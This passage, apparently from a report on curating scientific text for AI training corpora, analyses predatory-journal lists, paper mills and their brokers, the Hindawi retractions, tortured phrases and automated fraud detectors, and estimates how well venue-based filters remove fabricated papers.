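In this data, an ISSN also appears more often on references to legitimate venues (58.8%) than on references to predatory ones (37.8%). But the identity check widened this gap, because it could remove only references that had an ISSN, which lowered the predatory percentage. Before the check, 1,357 of 2,723 predatory references (49.8%) had one, so the gap was about 9 points rather than 21. Both gaps reflect whether an author included the ISSN in a bibliography entry, not whether the journal has one. Khanna and Willinsky's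 comparison is more direct, though it has no control group. They found that only 7,490 of Cabells' 15,470 titles (48%) came with an ISSN.

The lists also miss a lot. Florath examined 4,352 removals of journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals for not following its best practices, and only 4.9% involved a journal on any of the nine predatory lists. Counting these removals as predatory evidence would raise the strict total from 2,197 to 6,056. That is probably too many, because the directory has readmitted about 16% of the journals he could check. The software also failed to identify the venue for 26% of all references. Many of these references used abbreviated names of famous journals and conferences, but if just 0.1% of the unidentified references were predatory, the strict count would double.

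Nobody has checked a random sample of the verdicts by hand, and Florath acknowledges that he wrote the software he is testing. A manual check is difficult mainly because predatory references are rare. To show that no more than 0.051% of the remaining references are predatory, someone would have to check about 5,900 of them by hand and find no predatory ones.

The percentages describe what arXiv authors cite, which may be very different from what a training corpus contains, since a web crawler also collects papers that nobody has cited. arXiv is mostly computer science, physics and mathematics, so Florath's data cover little of medicine, where much of the earlier research on predatory journals took place. If 0.068% of the roughly 40 million papers in peS2o came from predatory journals, that would be about 27,000 papers, a fifteenth of what Shen and Björk estimated for 2014 alone. The true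 number could be much higher or lower, depending on which websites and archives the papers came from.

### Screening journals automatically

List compilers can't keep up by hand, partly because a publisher whose journal is caught can open another under a new name. Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Daniel Acuña (2025) trained a model to do a first pass, using 12,869 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals and 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. The model uses a journal's website and publication records. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), the patterns it picked up included questionable journals publishing unusually many articles, and their authors listing more affiliations and citing themselves more often.

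The team then ran the model on 15,191 open-access journals and had experts review a subset of those it flagged. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals* gives the resulting estimates:

| | Questionable | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 | 1,437 |
| Not flagged | about 1,780 | about 11,974 | 13,754 |
| Total | about 2,872 | about 12,319 | 15,191 |

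The team reports a false-positive rate of about 24%, which Acuña explained to Beadle, in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 "Questionable" Journals*, is the percentage of flagged journals that turn out to be legitimate (345 of 1,437). The false-positive rate in the medical sense, the percentage of legitimate journals that the model flags, is only about 2.8%. But the model finds only 38% of the questionable journals.

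Dropping the flagged journals would remove about three questionable journals for each legitimate one. That ratio is much better than in most of the invented examples earlier, but the questionable share of the pool would fall only from 18.9% to 12.9%. Because questionable journals publish so many articles, the effect on a corpus might be larger than these journal counts suggest.

Users can set a lower threshold to catch more questionable journals, but this also produces more false alarms. The model was trained on the directory's past decisions, so it probably shares some of the directory's blind spots. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Tool Flags Predatory Journals, Building a Firewall for Science*, it also makes mistakes with discontinued titles, book series that it takes for journals, and small societies with little online presence. Acuña, who founded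 a company that sells research-integrity tools, including this one, says people should make the final decision.

### The case against lists

The main objection to predatory lists is that they penalise journals, particularly those of small societies, for being poor, foreign or new. Khanna and Willinsky support this objection with data. They declare a conflict of interest because they belong to the project behind Open Journal Systems, free software that 25,671 active journals used in 2020, more than 80% of them in the Global South.

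Of the 50 publishers on Beall's list that used the software and were contacted, 14 replied, and seven of those charged authors nothing. The Ottawa definition doesn't mention fees, but Beall's list was supposed to identify publishers that exploit author fees. At least seven of the 50 (14%) therefore seem to be on it by mistake, and the true figure could be higher because most publishers never answered.

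Five publishers let Khanna and Willinsky look at their peer-review records. In spot checks, four had complete reviews for every article, and the fifth had no reviews for three of 20 articles. However, 24% of the reviews contained only a recommendation to publish. The publishers that opened their files were probably among the better ones, but a list of predatory publishers that includes them is a poor guide to whether anybody checked the papers.

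Compilers of these lists can rarely see a journal's reviews, so they rely on outward signs such as an unprofessional website, which partly reflect money and fluency in English. Cabells at least records its reasons for listing a journal, but only subscribers can read them (Stanford paid $3,500 in 2021), so journals generally can't see what they need to fix. Khanna and Willinsky found that seven of the ten Indonesian journals on Cabells' list belonged to one public university. They examined one of the seven closely and saw little sign of fraud.

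Defenders of lists can reply that the errors are real but affect few journals. Only 521 of the 25,671 journals using the software, or 2.0%, were on Beall's list or Cabells', although most of the journals come from the countries the objection concerns. Grudniewicz and colleagues put the burden of proof on the journal, and even a journal with little money can usually state its fees and name its editors. Researchers in poorer countries also have the most to lose if nobody warns them, since studies find that most authors in biomedical predatory journals are young researchers from developing countries. For the same reason, a list with many journals from one country isn't necessarily biased, and mistakes about individual publishers are better evidence of bias.

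This reply works less well for impact-factor cut-offs like Galactica's, which can exclude journals that nobody suspects of misconduct. Some evidence supports these cut-offs. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* examined more than 30,000 abstracts from 94 medical journals and estimated that false findings are more common in journals with lower impact factors, but found no such link with open access. These are averages, so they don't show that any particular low-impact journal is unreliable. In *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process in Open Access* (Wicherts, 2016), 231 authors rated how openly the subscription journals that published them handled peer review. Higher ratings were associated with better peer review but not with impact factor, so a journal's openness about its process may be a fairer test than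 its citations.

A builder who wants to keep small journals can treat a listing as a reason to check the papers before dropping them. Journals on the platform published an average of 38.8 articles in 2020, so at that rate the 521 listed ones would have published about 20,000. Litvak paid $0.30 a paper for a model to look for errors, and checking all 20,000 at that price would cost about $6,000.

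## Paper mills inside reputable journals

Lists of predatory journals classify whole journals, so they miss fabricated papers in journals that nobody suspects. Paper mills specialise in placing such papers. In infoDOCKET's *Authorship for Sale* (2025), an extract from an investigation by *Nature*, Abalkina conservatively estimates that the industry is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She attributes its growth to the rising number of researchers and to countries that require them to publish in international journals.

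### From template to journal

Mills differ, but the business usually runs something like this:

1. Writers turn out manuscripts in bulk. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, describe templates of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms change. Mills also reuse images.
2. The mill advertises places on the author list, on its website or on the messaging app Telegram. Offers from the Russia-based mill in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* gave the topic, the price, the deadline, and the journal's database listing and citation rank. Buyers learned the journal's name only after they paid. By March 2022 the mill claimed to have sold 5,961 places.
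3. The mill, or a broker who deals with journals on its behalf, finds somewhere to publish. It may submit one manuscript to several journals at once, or arrange the outcome beforehand with an editor.
4. A cooperating editor sends the manuscript to reviewers in the same ring, who approve it quickly.
5. The paper appears with the buyers' names on it. The mill may change the wording first, so that nobody can match the paper to the advertisement.

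A builder can remove a predatory journal's papers together because they share a venue label. Mill papers in a good journal have exactly the same labels as the sound papers. If 2% of a journal's papers come from a mill, a builder relying on these labels can either keep them all or drop the journal and lose 49 sound papers for each fake.

### The price of a label

Paper mills' advertisements show how much their customers care about venue labels. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements, dating from 2020 to 2026, from seven mills in seven countries. Of these, 12,012 (64%) mention Scopus and 5,136 (27%) mention Web of Science. Four of the mills never name the journal, but often state its indexing and approximate rank, such as "Scopus Q1" for the top quarter of journals by citations. Among advertisements that name a venue, the most common publishers are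 Elsevier, the engineering society IEEE and Springer Nature.

The median price of a first-author place is $788, and prices range from $57 to $5,631. Richardson (2026) estimates in *A scientific paper will cost you around $800* that all five places on a five-author paper would cost about $3,000. That is within reach of a doctor or lecturer whose promotion depends on a listed paper.

The seven mills are not a representative sample, because the team chose channels with text that was easy to process. An advertisement also doesn't prove that a paper was published, or that it appeared in the promised journal. The Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching its site and added 17,763 fake contracts, with titles derived from published papers. The team could exclude them because they had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

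However, some advertised papers do get published. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you* (2026) reports that several advertisements seem to match papers later published in the targeted journals under identical titles. Richardson also reprints the abstract of a larger study, in which Abalkina and three colleagues compared more than 4,000 offers with the proceedings of IEEE conferences and found 1,720 advertised papers in 286 proceedings. These made up as much as 23.5% of a conference's papers. The share across all IEEE conferences is tiny, because their proceedings since 2003 hold about 2.3 million papers, but the researchers could only find papers whose advertisements they had.

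### Editors, image banks and brokers

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how mill papers get past editors. It starts with *PLOS ONE*, one of the journals that rejected Bohannon's fake paper. The journal names the editor who handled each article, so the researchers could test whether retracted articles clustered around certain editors. For each of 18,329 editors, they compared the number of retracted articles with the number expected by chance, allowing for changes in the retraction rate over time. They did the same for articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers.

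The tests picked out 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that concentration is expected, because the team selected the editors for handling problem articles. But 25 of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, who served as editors from 2020 to 2023 and were based at institutions in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted. Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether a commercial mill organised this or the editors were doing each other favours.

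The editor's name is therefore a much better label than the journal's. The journal has published 276,956 articles and retracted 702, so excluding all of it would lose nearly 400 other articles for each retracted one. Excluding only what the 45 editors handled would remove about 3,600 articles, of which 212 are retracted, or about 16 others for each retracted one. Few journals name the editors who handled their articles, though. In Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025), Renee Hoch of PLOS said that the study used PLOS data partly because the publisher is open about its editors. She also said that PLOS has since tightened its screening of papers, authors and editors, and that the problem affects the whole industry.

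Image reuse provides evidence that mills work in batches. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 articles using PubPeer users' reports of the same images appearing in different articles. The linked articles clustered by date and publisher, as expected if a mill illustrates a batch from one bank of pictures and places it through the same contacts. Springer Nature published 16.2% of them, Wiley 11.2% and Elsevier 9.7%. Two papers on different experiments can't both be accurate if they show the same image as their own result, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 articles.

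Brokers that sell publication can switch to other journals when a database removes the ones they use. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) advertises guaranteed publication in journals listed on its website. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. It included 188 different journals in all, of which Scopus indexed 106 and Web of Science 51. Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 Scopus journals on the 2020 list (33.3%), compared with 147 of its 27,197 active journals overall (0.5%). Some of the removed journals disappeared from ARDA's site at the same time in May 2021, and new ones replaced them.

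Few of ARDA's journals are respected, and 17 of them are probably hijacked. The team read through five journals from the list and found that between 34.0% and 98.7% of the articles in each fell outside the journal's subject. A journal on HIV care had printed an article on roasting hazelnuts. Comparing an article's topic with its journal's title would catch many of these off-topic articles, but not the articles that share images at the big publishers.

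### Hindawi

Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, had the largest known infiltration by paper mills. It was vulnerable because of its special issues, collections of papers on one topic that a guest editor assembles. Authors paid a fee per paper, so every special issue brought in money. According to the blog deevybee (2023), corrupt guest editors could use fake peer review to fill these issues with fraudulent papers. Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) reports that one journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, went from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in part of 2022, largely through special issues.

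In April 2022 a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue, and Hindawi's staff began to investigate. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) describes the signs they found, such as people who reviewed many papers and returned their reviews extremely quickly. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions in Retraction Watch's database up to February 2026. That is 320 for every 10,000 papers Hindawi published from 1997 on, compared with 3.97 at Elsevier.

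Retractions, like corrections, depend on how hard a publisher looks for problems, as Oppenlaender points out. Scancar and colleagues trained a model to recognise text that resembles mill papers, and it flagged 39,753 of Elsevier's cancer papers. If 30% of those are false alarms, about 28,000 remain, about four times Elsevier's 6,520 retractions in all fields. Hindawi's remaining papers have at least been investigated.

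Hindawi also shows how a publisher's name can stop being a reliable label. Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Wiley will drop the brand and fold Hindawi's 200 journals into its own 2,000. Oppenlaender found that Hindawi's DOIs had moved to Wiley's record at Crossref, the agency that registers them. A filter that blocks Hindawi by publisher may now miss those papers, and one that accepts Wiley journals will include them. Half of Hindawi's retractions came more than 480 days after publication, so a corpus collected in 2022 may contain thousands of papers that were retracted only later.

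### Which fields mills favour

Richardson and colleagues compared closely related topics in the biology of RNA, the molecule that carries and regulates genetic instructions. Corrections of ordinary errors ran at 1.5% to 2.5% a year in all of them, which suggests that readers check each topic about equally hard. Retraction rates differed far more:

| Topic | Peak retraction rate |
|---|---|
| CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing | about 0.1% |
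| Transfer RNAs and cancer | about 1% |
| Circular RNAs | about 2.5% |
| MicroRNAs and cancer | about 4% |
| Long non-coding RNAs | about 4% |

A forty-fold difference between neighbouring topics is hard to explain by honest mistakes, given the similar correction rates. Scancar and colleagues found a similar spread within cancer research. Their model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but under 2% in areas such as epidemiology and supportive care. This may be partly because laboratory studies of genes and cell lines are easier to fake from a template than studies of named populations.

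### Formulaic papers with real data

Papers can also be mass-produced from real data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has public data on hundreds of variables, which free software can download and analyse automatically. An author can pick one variable, such as vitamin D, and one illness, such as depression, and report that the two are associated. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this kind in 147 journals. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

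If 28 teams each test a factor that has nothing to do with depression, the chance that at least one gets a "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold is

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 76\%.$$

Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers that reported a link with depression and adjusted the results for the number of tests. Only 13 remained significant. Some authors also seem to have chosen convenient years of data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years, generally without saying why.

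The journals that published these papers have an average impact factor of 3.6, so most would probably pass a cut-off of 1 like Galactica's. The text is orderly and the data are genuine. Reviewers of a single paper cannot know that 27 other teams tested something else. Nobody has shown that mills wrote these papers, and anyone with a laptop can use the method, but Suchak and colleagues see it as ideal for mills.

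Some paper-mill papers can be identified because they repeat another paper's analysis. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 NHANES papers, in 112 journals, that tested the same pair of variables as another paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Ordinary deduplication, which looks for matching text, would probably keep them all.

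Other public databases show the same pattern. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) found signs of exploitation in nine, including NHANES, UK Biobank and the US register of drug side effects. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these nine databases, about twice as many as expected from the earlier trend. Some publishers have responded. In May 2025, Frontiers, whose journals published 22% of the 341 papers in Suchak's study, began requiring independent validation for all studies of health datasets, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025).

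### How much of the literature is fabricated

Estimates of the fabricated share range over two orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things:

| What the estimate counts | Share | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers at ten publishers | 0.11% | Oppenlaender |
| US-funded scientists who admitted falsifying data in the previous three years | 0.2% to 0.5% | Survey cited by Richardson and colleagues |
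| Articles from 1995 to 2014 with improperly duplicated images | 3.8%, at least half of them suggesting deliberate manipulation | Image study cited by Richardson and colleagues |
| Suspected mill papers in biology and medicine | 3% | Estimate cited by Scancar and colleagues |
| Cancer papers that resemble retracted mill papers | 9.87% | Scancar and colleagues |
| Submissions of probable mill origin at some publishers | up to 14% | Publishers' reports cited by Richardson and colleagues |

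Retractions give a lower bound on the number of fraudulent papers, since Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 28.7% of the papers that experts already suspected. The survey misses people who don't confess, and the image study misses any fabrication that doesn't involve a reused picture. The submissions figure, however, includes manuscripts that journals later rejected.

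The cancer estimate is the largest for published papers and the one with the most detail behind it. Scancar and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones, then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. In tests it caught 87% of mill papers (its sensitivity, $s$) and correctly passed 96% or 99% of genuine ones, depending on the test set (its specificity, $c$). If the model flags a share $f$ of all papers, the true share $\pi$ follows from

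$$\pi = \frac{f - (1 - c)}{s + c - 1}.$$

With $f = 0.0987$, this gives 7.1% for a specificity of 96% and 10.3% for 99%.

Both results depend on the genuine papers in the tests, which came mainly from elite journals and from Nordic or Taiwanese authors. If the model wrongly flags one in ten ordinary papers, the formula gives a true share of about zero. An error rate that high seems unlikely for most of the literature, because the model flags only 2% of American cancer papers and around 1% of all cancer papers from the early 2000s.

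The doubt is greater for China, where the model flags 36% of papers. The tests contained too few ordinary Chinese papers to show how often the model flags them by mistake. Scancar and colleagues are reassured that 90% of the mill papers the model missed had Chinese first authors, against 47% of the test papers overall. But mill papers were half of the test set, so if nearly all the Chinese papers were in that half, about 94% of the mill papers had Chinese first authors, and 90% among the misses is about what chance would produce.

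It is also uncertain how fast the share is growing. Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, retracted papers every 3.3 years and the whole literature every 15. At those rates, mill papers would increase tenfold in five years while the literature grew by a quarter. They warn that more searching could produce such a trend by itself, and that large-scale fraud may always have existed undetected. Scancar's model reduces the first problem by applying the same test to every year. The share it flagged rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s, doubling roughly every five years, and levelled off after 2022. The growth is therefore probably real but slower than the 1.5-year figure suggests, although the model was trained mostly on papers from the last decade or so and may miss older kinds of fake papers.

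### Putting the estimates into the calculation

The cancer data also allow a rough measurement of a likelihood ratio. In 2022 the model flagged 3,383 of the 28,991 cancer papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor. For all journals, Scancar and colleagues give 26,457 flagged papers out of 171,656 in a year of the early 2020s. If that is also 2022, the top journals published 12.8% of the flagged papers and 17.6% of the others, so the ratio is

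$$\frac{0.128}{0.176} \approx 0.73.$$

Publication in a top journal is therefore only weak evidence that a paper is genuine. Some of the model's examples of genuine papers came from *Cell* and similar journals, so it may flag too few of their papers, and the true ratio could be closer to 1. The ratio could also be further from 1, because false alarms add genuine papers to the flagged group.

A different rule would exclude only journals that a database has removed. Richardson and colleagues project that only about 10% of suspected mill papers will ever be in such a journal. If we assume that 1% of sound papers are too, which is twice the removal rate of Scopus journals in their study, the rule would keep about 90% of suspected mill papers and 99% of sound ones, a ratio of $0.90/0.99 \approx 0.91$.

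For a low base rate, take 2%, from the image study's probably deliberate cases. For a high one, take 10%, from cancer research:

| Rule | Fabricated share before | Fabricated share after | Sound papers lost per fabricated paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top tenth of journals | 2% | 1.5% | 46 |
| Keep only the top tenth of journals | 10% | 7.5% | 8.5 |
| Drop journals that a database removed | 2% | 1.8% | 4.9 |
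| Drop journals that a database removed | 10% | 9.2% | 0.9 |

Dropping the removed journals loses few sound papers and is worth doing, though it leaves about nine-tenths of the fabricated papers in place. Keeping only the top journals leaves a cleaner corpus but discards over 80% of the sound papers. Removing every retracted paper loses almost no sound papers, but if retractions are 0.11% of the literature, it can lower a fabricated share of 2% only to about 1.9%.

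None of these rules greatly reduces the share of fabricated papers on the topics that mills favour. If every flagged gastric-cancer paper is fabricated, fakes make up 22% of the papers on the disease, and keeping only the top tenth of journals would lower that share to about 17%.

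## Tortured phrases and other signs of fabrication in the text

Selecting text by journal does little to exclude fabricated papers published in good journals. Some of those papers contain telltale wording that a program can search for in any venue. The best-known sign is the tortured phrase, an odd rewording of a standard technical term left by software used to hide copying.

### How software makes them

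Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) coined the term in *Tortured phrases*. They suspected that such phrases came from spinners, tools that rewrite a text by replacing its words with synonyms. One of these, Spinbot, rewrites up to 10,000 characters for free. It turned "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" into "The way to hellfire is cleared with honest goals".

A proverb survives this better than a technical term does. "Random" and "arbitrary" are near-synonyms, and so are "forest" and "timberland", but a random forest is a statistical method and an arbitrary timberland is nothing. Cabanac and colleagues found these among others:

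| Standard term | Tortured version |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | counterfeit consciousness |
| deep neural network | profound neural organization |
| signal to noise | flag to clamor |
| mean square error | mean square blunder |
| naïve Bayes | gullible Bayes |
| kinetic energy | motor vitality |

Plagiarism checkers mostly look for matching strings of words, so a spun passage can get past them. One paper's literature review consists of other researchers' abstracts in spun form. In one abstract, CNN (convolutional neural network) has become "Cable News Network". Another reports how accurately a program classified Turkish tweets about banking, football, telecoms and retail. It keeps all the percentages from the original but turns "telecom" into "correspondence", so spun text can be partly true even when its wording is garbled.

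### What else produces odd wording

Researchers who write in a second language rarely produce tortured phrases. Besançon (2025) points out in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* that they know the standard terms of their own field. Plagiarism Today's *Using Tortured Phrases to Spot Problematic Papers* is more lenient and attributes the phrases very often to bad translation. The evidence favours paraphrasing software, since Cabanac and colleagues got the tortured versions back when they fed the standard terms from their list into Spinbot. Translation could still explain a single odd phrase, so the number of different phrases in a paper matters. CNRS News, from the French national research agency, reports that at least 98% of papers with two or more such phrases are confirmed as plagiarism on reassessment.

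Scanning and file conversion damage text differently, by losing letters or running columns together. Merged columns apparently produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, found the word "erefore" unusually often in retracted physical-science papers and attributed it to the conversion of "therefore" from PDF files.

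Language models normally use the right terms. The clumsiest traces they leave are phrases copied from the chat window, such as "regenerate response" and "as of my last knowledge update in", which Besançon lists among those in published papers. People do confuse tortured phrases with language-model output. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions a journal that had to correct its retraction notice for an article from February 2022, apparently because the journal had overlooked that tortured phrases are older than language models. But a language model can produce tortured phrases on request. Besançon had one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym, and it turned "visualization concepts" into "depiction notions". A tortured phrase is therefore evidence that somebody substituted synonyms, but it doesn't identify the tool.

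### Microprocessors and Microsystems

In May 2021 Cabanac and colleagues searched Dimensions, a full-text index of scholarly papers, for 30 tortured phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. Its venue labels suggested good quality. It had existed since 1976, Scopus and Web of Science both listed it, and its impact factor had risen from 0.471 in 2015 to 1.161 in 2019, which would pass a cut-off of 1.

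The team then examined 1,078 articles from volumes published between February 2018 and June 2021. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in the volumes from 2018 to 2020 and 25 days in those from early 2021, when the journal accepted nearly three times as many papers as in the same months of 2020. Dozens of papers also shared almost identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance. Of the 404 papers accepted within 30 days, 394 (97.5%) had authors in mainland China, compared with 9.5% of those that took more than 40 days.

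The papers themselves were worse than the dates suggested. An article about nursing after heart-valve surgery included a diagram of a water-leak detector taken from an electronics website. Another referred to a theorem that appears nowhere in it, and a third cited literature that doesn't exist.

Cabanac and colleagues also ran the abstracts through a detector for text from GPT-2, an early language model. Among the papers accepted in under 30 days, 81% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 3% of Elsevier articles in general. But 36% of the abstracts they had translated from Chinese with Google Translate also scored above 0.9, so the detector was partly picking up machine translation.

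They estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. Elsevier attached expressions of concern to about 400 articles in six special issues. According to Plagiarism Today, the publisher explained that a "configuration error" had let the articles bypass parts of the editorial process. A dataset builder who collected the journal in spring 2021 would have found nothing wrong with its labels, and no reader had yet commented on PubPeer about any of the 1,078 articles.

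### The Problematic Paper Screener

The Problematic Paper Screener (2021) is a public website that searches for such papers continuously. It works like this:

1. Readers report odd phrases. The administrators add the ones that seldom occur in honest text to a list of "fingerprints".
2. A program searches Dimensions for the phrases. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* puts the coverage at 130 million publications every week. As the screener's FAQ explains, a search for three words can match any five-word window that contains all three, which catches variants.
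3. The site lists the matching papers with the phrases found in each.
4. A person reads each paper and marks it as problematic or genuine. Problematic ones go on PubPeer, where publishers can see the evidence.

The screener's results need human review, partly because a phrase such as "enormous information" can appear in genuine papers. Besançon expected the screener to flag his own essay because it quotes many tortured phrases.

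*Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) reports that in October 2023 the list held around 3,000 phrases and the screener had flagged 11,945 papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,545 phrases and 18,582 flagged documents by February 2025. That is the most recent published total for documents, though the list passed 7,000 phrases later that year. The flagged documents amount to about 143 per million papers indexed, compared with about four per million for earlier nonsense papers generated by programs such as SCIgen.

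Publishers have acted on only some of the flagged papers. Clausse and colleagues counted about 2,900 retractions among them, or 16%. Besançon found 6,583 flagged papers from IEEE alone. He has reported a few hundred of them, and most are still in print. Retractions continue, and in October 2026 IOP Publishing withdrew nearly 100 papers from three conference series, including a paper that called smart homes "shrewd homes", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

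The list also misses papers, because somebody has to notice a phrase before the screener can search for it. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found two papers with tortured phrases in a sample of 101, which suggests a true rate between 0.2% and 7%. The screener identified nine more among the 7,375 papers in the original search. The 11 papers are 0.15% of that search, which is below the estimated range.

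Searching for tortured phrases works best where vocabulary is rigid. In the social sciences, "civil war" and "internal war" are both genuine terms, though Clausse and colleagues at first took one for a spun version of the other. They then searched for mismatched abbreviations instead, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". In a repository of 87,233 documents, a program flagged 9,322. The team confirmed 5,048 as false alarms and found five problematic documents. Many of the false alarms were foreign institutions whose English names don't match their initials. Problematic documents were so rare in the repository that nearly every match was a false alarm, even though the program was looking for something specific.

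### Detectors that don't need a list

Martel and colleagues built a program to find tortured phrases that nobody has listed yet. It hides each word in a sentence and uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to predict it. If SciBERT gives the actual word a very low probability, the program flags the whole noun phrase. In the test, the program found 87% of the tortured phrases, and 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor".

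These scores come from a small test of 100 hand-annotated sentences, which the team drew from text already rich in tortured phrases. How far precision falls in ordinary text can be estimated from the results for single words. At that level the program found 81% of tortured words and wrongly flagged 30% of ordinary ones, with a precision of 0.32. Those figures imply that about 15% of the test words were tortured. If only one word in a thousand were tortured, precision would fall to

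$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.001}{0.81 \times 0.001 + 0.30 \times 0.999} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Martel and colleagues intend the program to suggest new phrases to experts, and it may be good enough for that, but it would be useless as a filter for training text.

Bless and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise retracted papers by their language in general. Retracted papers repeat words more and are fond of adverbs such as "vigorously". The team matched 3,605 retracted paper-mill articles with an equal number of other papers from the same years and fields, and fine-tuned several language models to tell them apart. The best scored 0.93 for mill papers on F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

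$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

It scored the same on randomly generated papers but only 0.80 on falsified data, because invented numbers needn't affect the prose.

Bless and colleagues then applied the classifiers to more than 300,000 abstracts from 1980 to 2024. The best one flagged up to 20% of papers in a year, and another flagged about half as many. A simpler method, based on word frequencies, also peaked at about half the best classifier's rate. When they tested the simpler method on text with no retracted papers, its estimate still reached 15%. They conclude that the true share is probably below their estimate of 10% to 15%, and that the methods are better at showing trends than at measuring the share. The estimates rose along with confirmed paper-mill retractions (a correlation of 0.79), although any two series that grow over the same years will correlate to some extent.

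The main weakness of the tests is that they include almost no ordinary papers, such as honest but dull studies that nobody cites, and no fraud that went undetected. Bless and colleagues used the most cited papers in each field for comparison because such papers are less likely to be fraudulent. Half the test papers were fraudulent. If 2% of papers come from mills and the classifier is right 93% of the time on both mill papers and genuine ones, only 21% of the papers it flags will be mill papers. The true figure is probably lower, since an ordinary paper should be harder to recognise as genuine than a famous one. Bless and colleagues warn that the classifiers may also penalise second-language writers and people who use cheap translation services.

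*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) added information about reputation. Its fine-tuned language model uses a biomedical paper's title and abstract, its authors' citation records, how often their institutions' work is cited, and the journal's rank to predict whether the paper is retracted. Its F1 score averaged 76.2 out of 100 across five test sets. Flagging every paper would have scored about 47, because between 22% and 39% of the papers in each test set were retracted.

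Without the reputation data, the score fell to 66.5. This is some of the better evidence that venue labels and author information together add something to the title and abstract. But some of the gain may be circular. The system marks a journal's rank as missing if it can't find one, and Chen and colleagues noticed that missing values tend to go with worse papers. A journal that lost its rank because of mass retractions would also be marked as missing.

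Relying on reputation also appears to bias the system. Chen and colleagues compared its predictions for similar papers from high- and low-ranked journals, and found signs of bias related to low journal rank in 46.1% of 2,192 cases. One remedy, in which two models argue for and against each paper and a third decides, reduced the total number of bias cases by 30.5% but lowered F1 by 2.7 points. Another reduced them by 81.5%, but F1 fell to 49.9, little better than the score from flagging every paper.

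In the test sets, a bad paper also has the label "good" if nobody has retracted it, and honest errors have the same label as fraud. This matters to a corpus builder, who wants to know about the bad papers that journals haven't dealt with.

### Fluent fabrication

Tortured phrases are a sign that someone copied text and disguised it badly. They don't help detect a clinical trial that somebody invented and wrote up in good English. Even for the years when spinners were popular, they catch few fabricated papers. CNRS News reports more than 1,500 papers with at least two such phrases among the nearly 6 million published in 2021. If 2% of that year's papers, or about 120,000, were fabricated, the phrases caught little more than 1% of them.

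If a paper contains two tortured phrases, something is almost certainly wrong with it, but hardly any papers have them. A venue label such as a journal's listing covers most papers but only slightly changes the odds that a paper is sound.

Language models have removed much of the reason to use a spinner, but tortured phrases had not disappeared by the end of 2023. Papers with at least two such phrases numbered 416 in 2018, 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and over 1,500 in 2021. Martel and colleagues found 1,278 flagged papers that had appeared in 2023 by mid-October, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, though that count isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the list of phrases had grown. Clausse and colleagues found a few examples from 2024. No yearly counts seem to have come out since, and recent papers are always undercounted until readers notice the new phrases. A decline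 is likely, but the published data don't yet demonstrate one.

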